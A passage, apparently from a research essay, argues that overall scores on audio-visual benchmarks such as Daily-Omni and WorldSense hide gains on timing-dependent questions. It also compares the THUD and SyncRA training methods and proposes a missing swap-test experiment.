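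An overall score is a poor way to detect such an effect. A 10-point improvement on Daily-Omni's questions about coinciding events would raise the overall score by only two points, roughly the benchmark's margin of error. Dependence on timing would be easier to see if researchers reported scores on those questions separately, before and after training.

The lack of any need for fine timing therefore explains more of the flat scores, at least for Daily-Omni and WorldSense. But the training methods are also narrow. THUD trained a model to report an offset. SyncRA trained a model to find the scene that goes with a phrase, but that model can't report an offset. A missing experiment is to run the swap test on THUD's trained model, which would show whether learning to notice a late sound also helps a model find what was on screen when the sound occurred.
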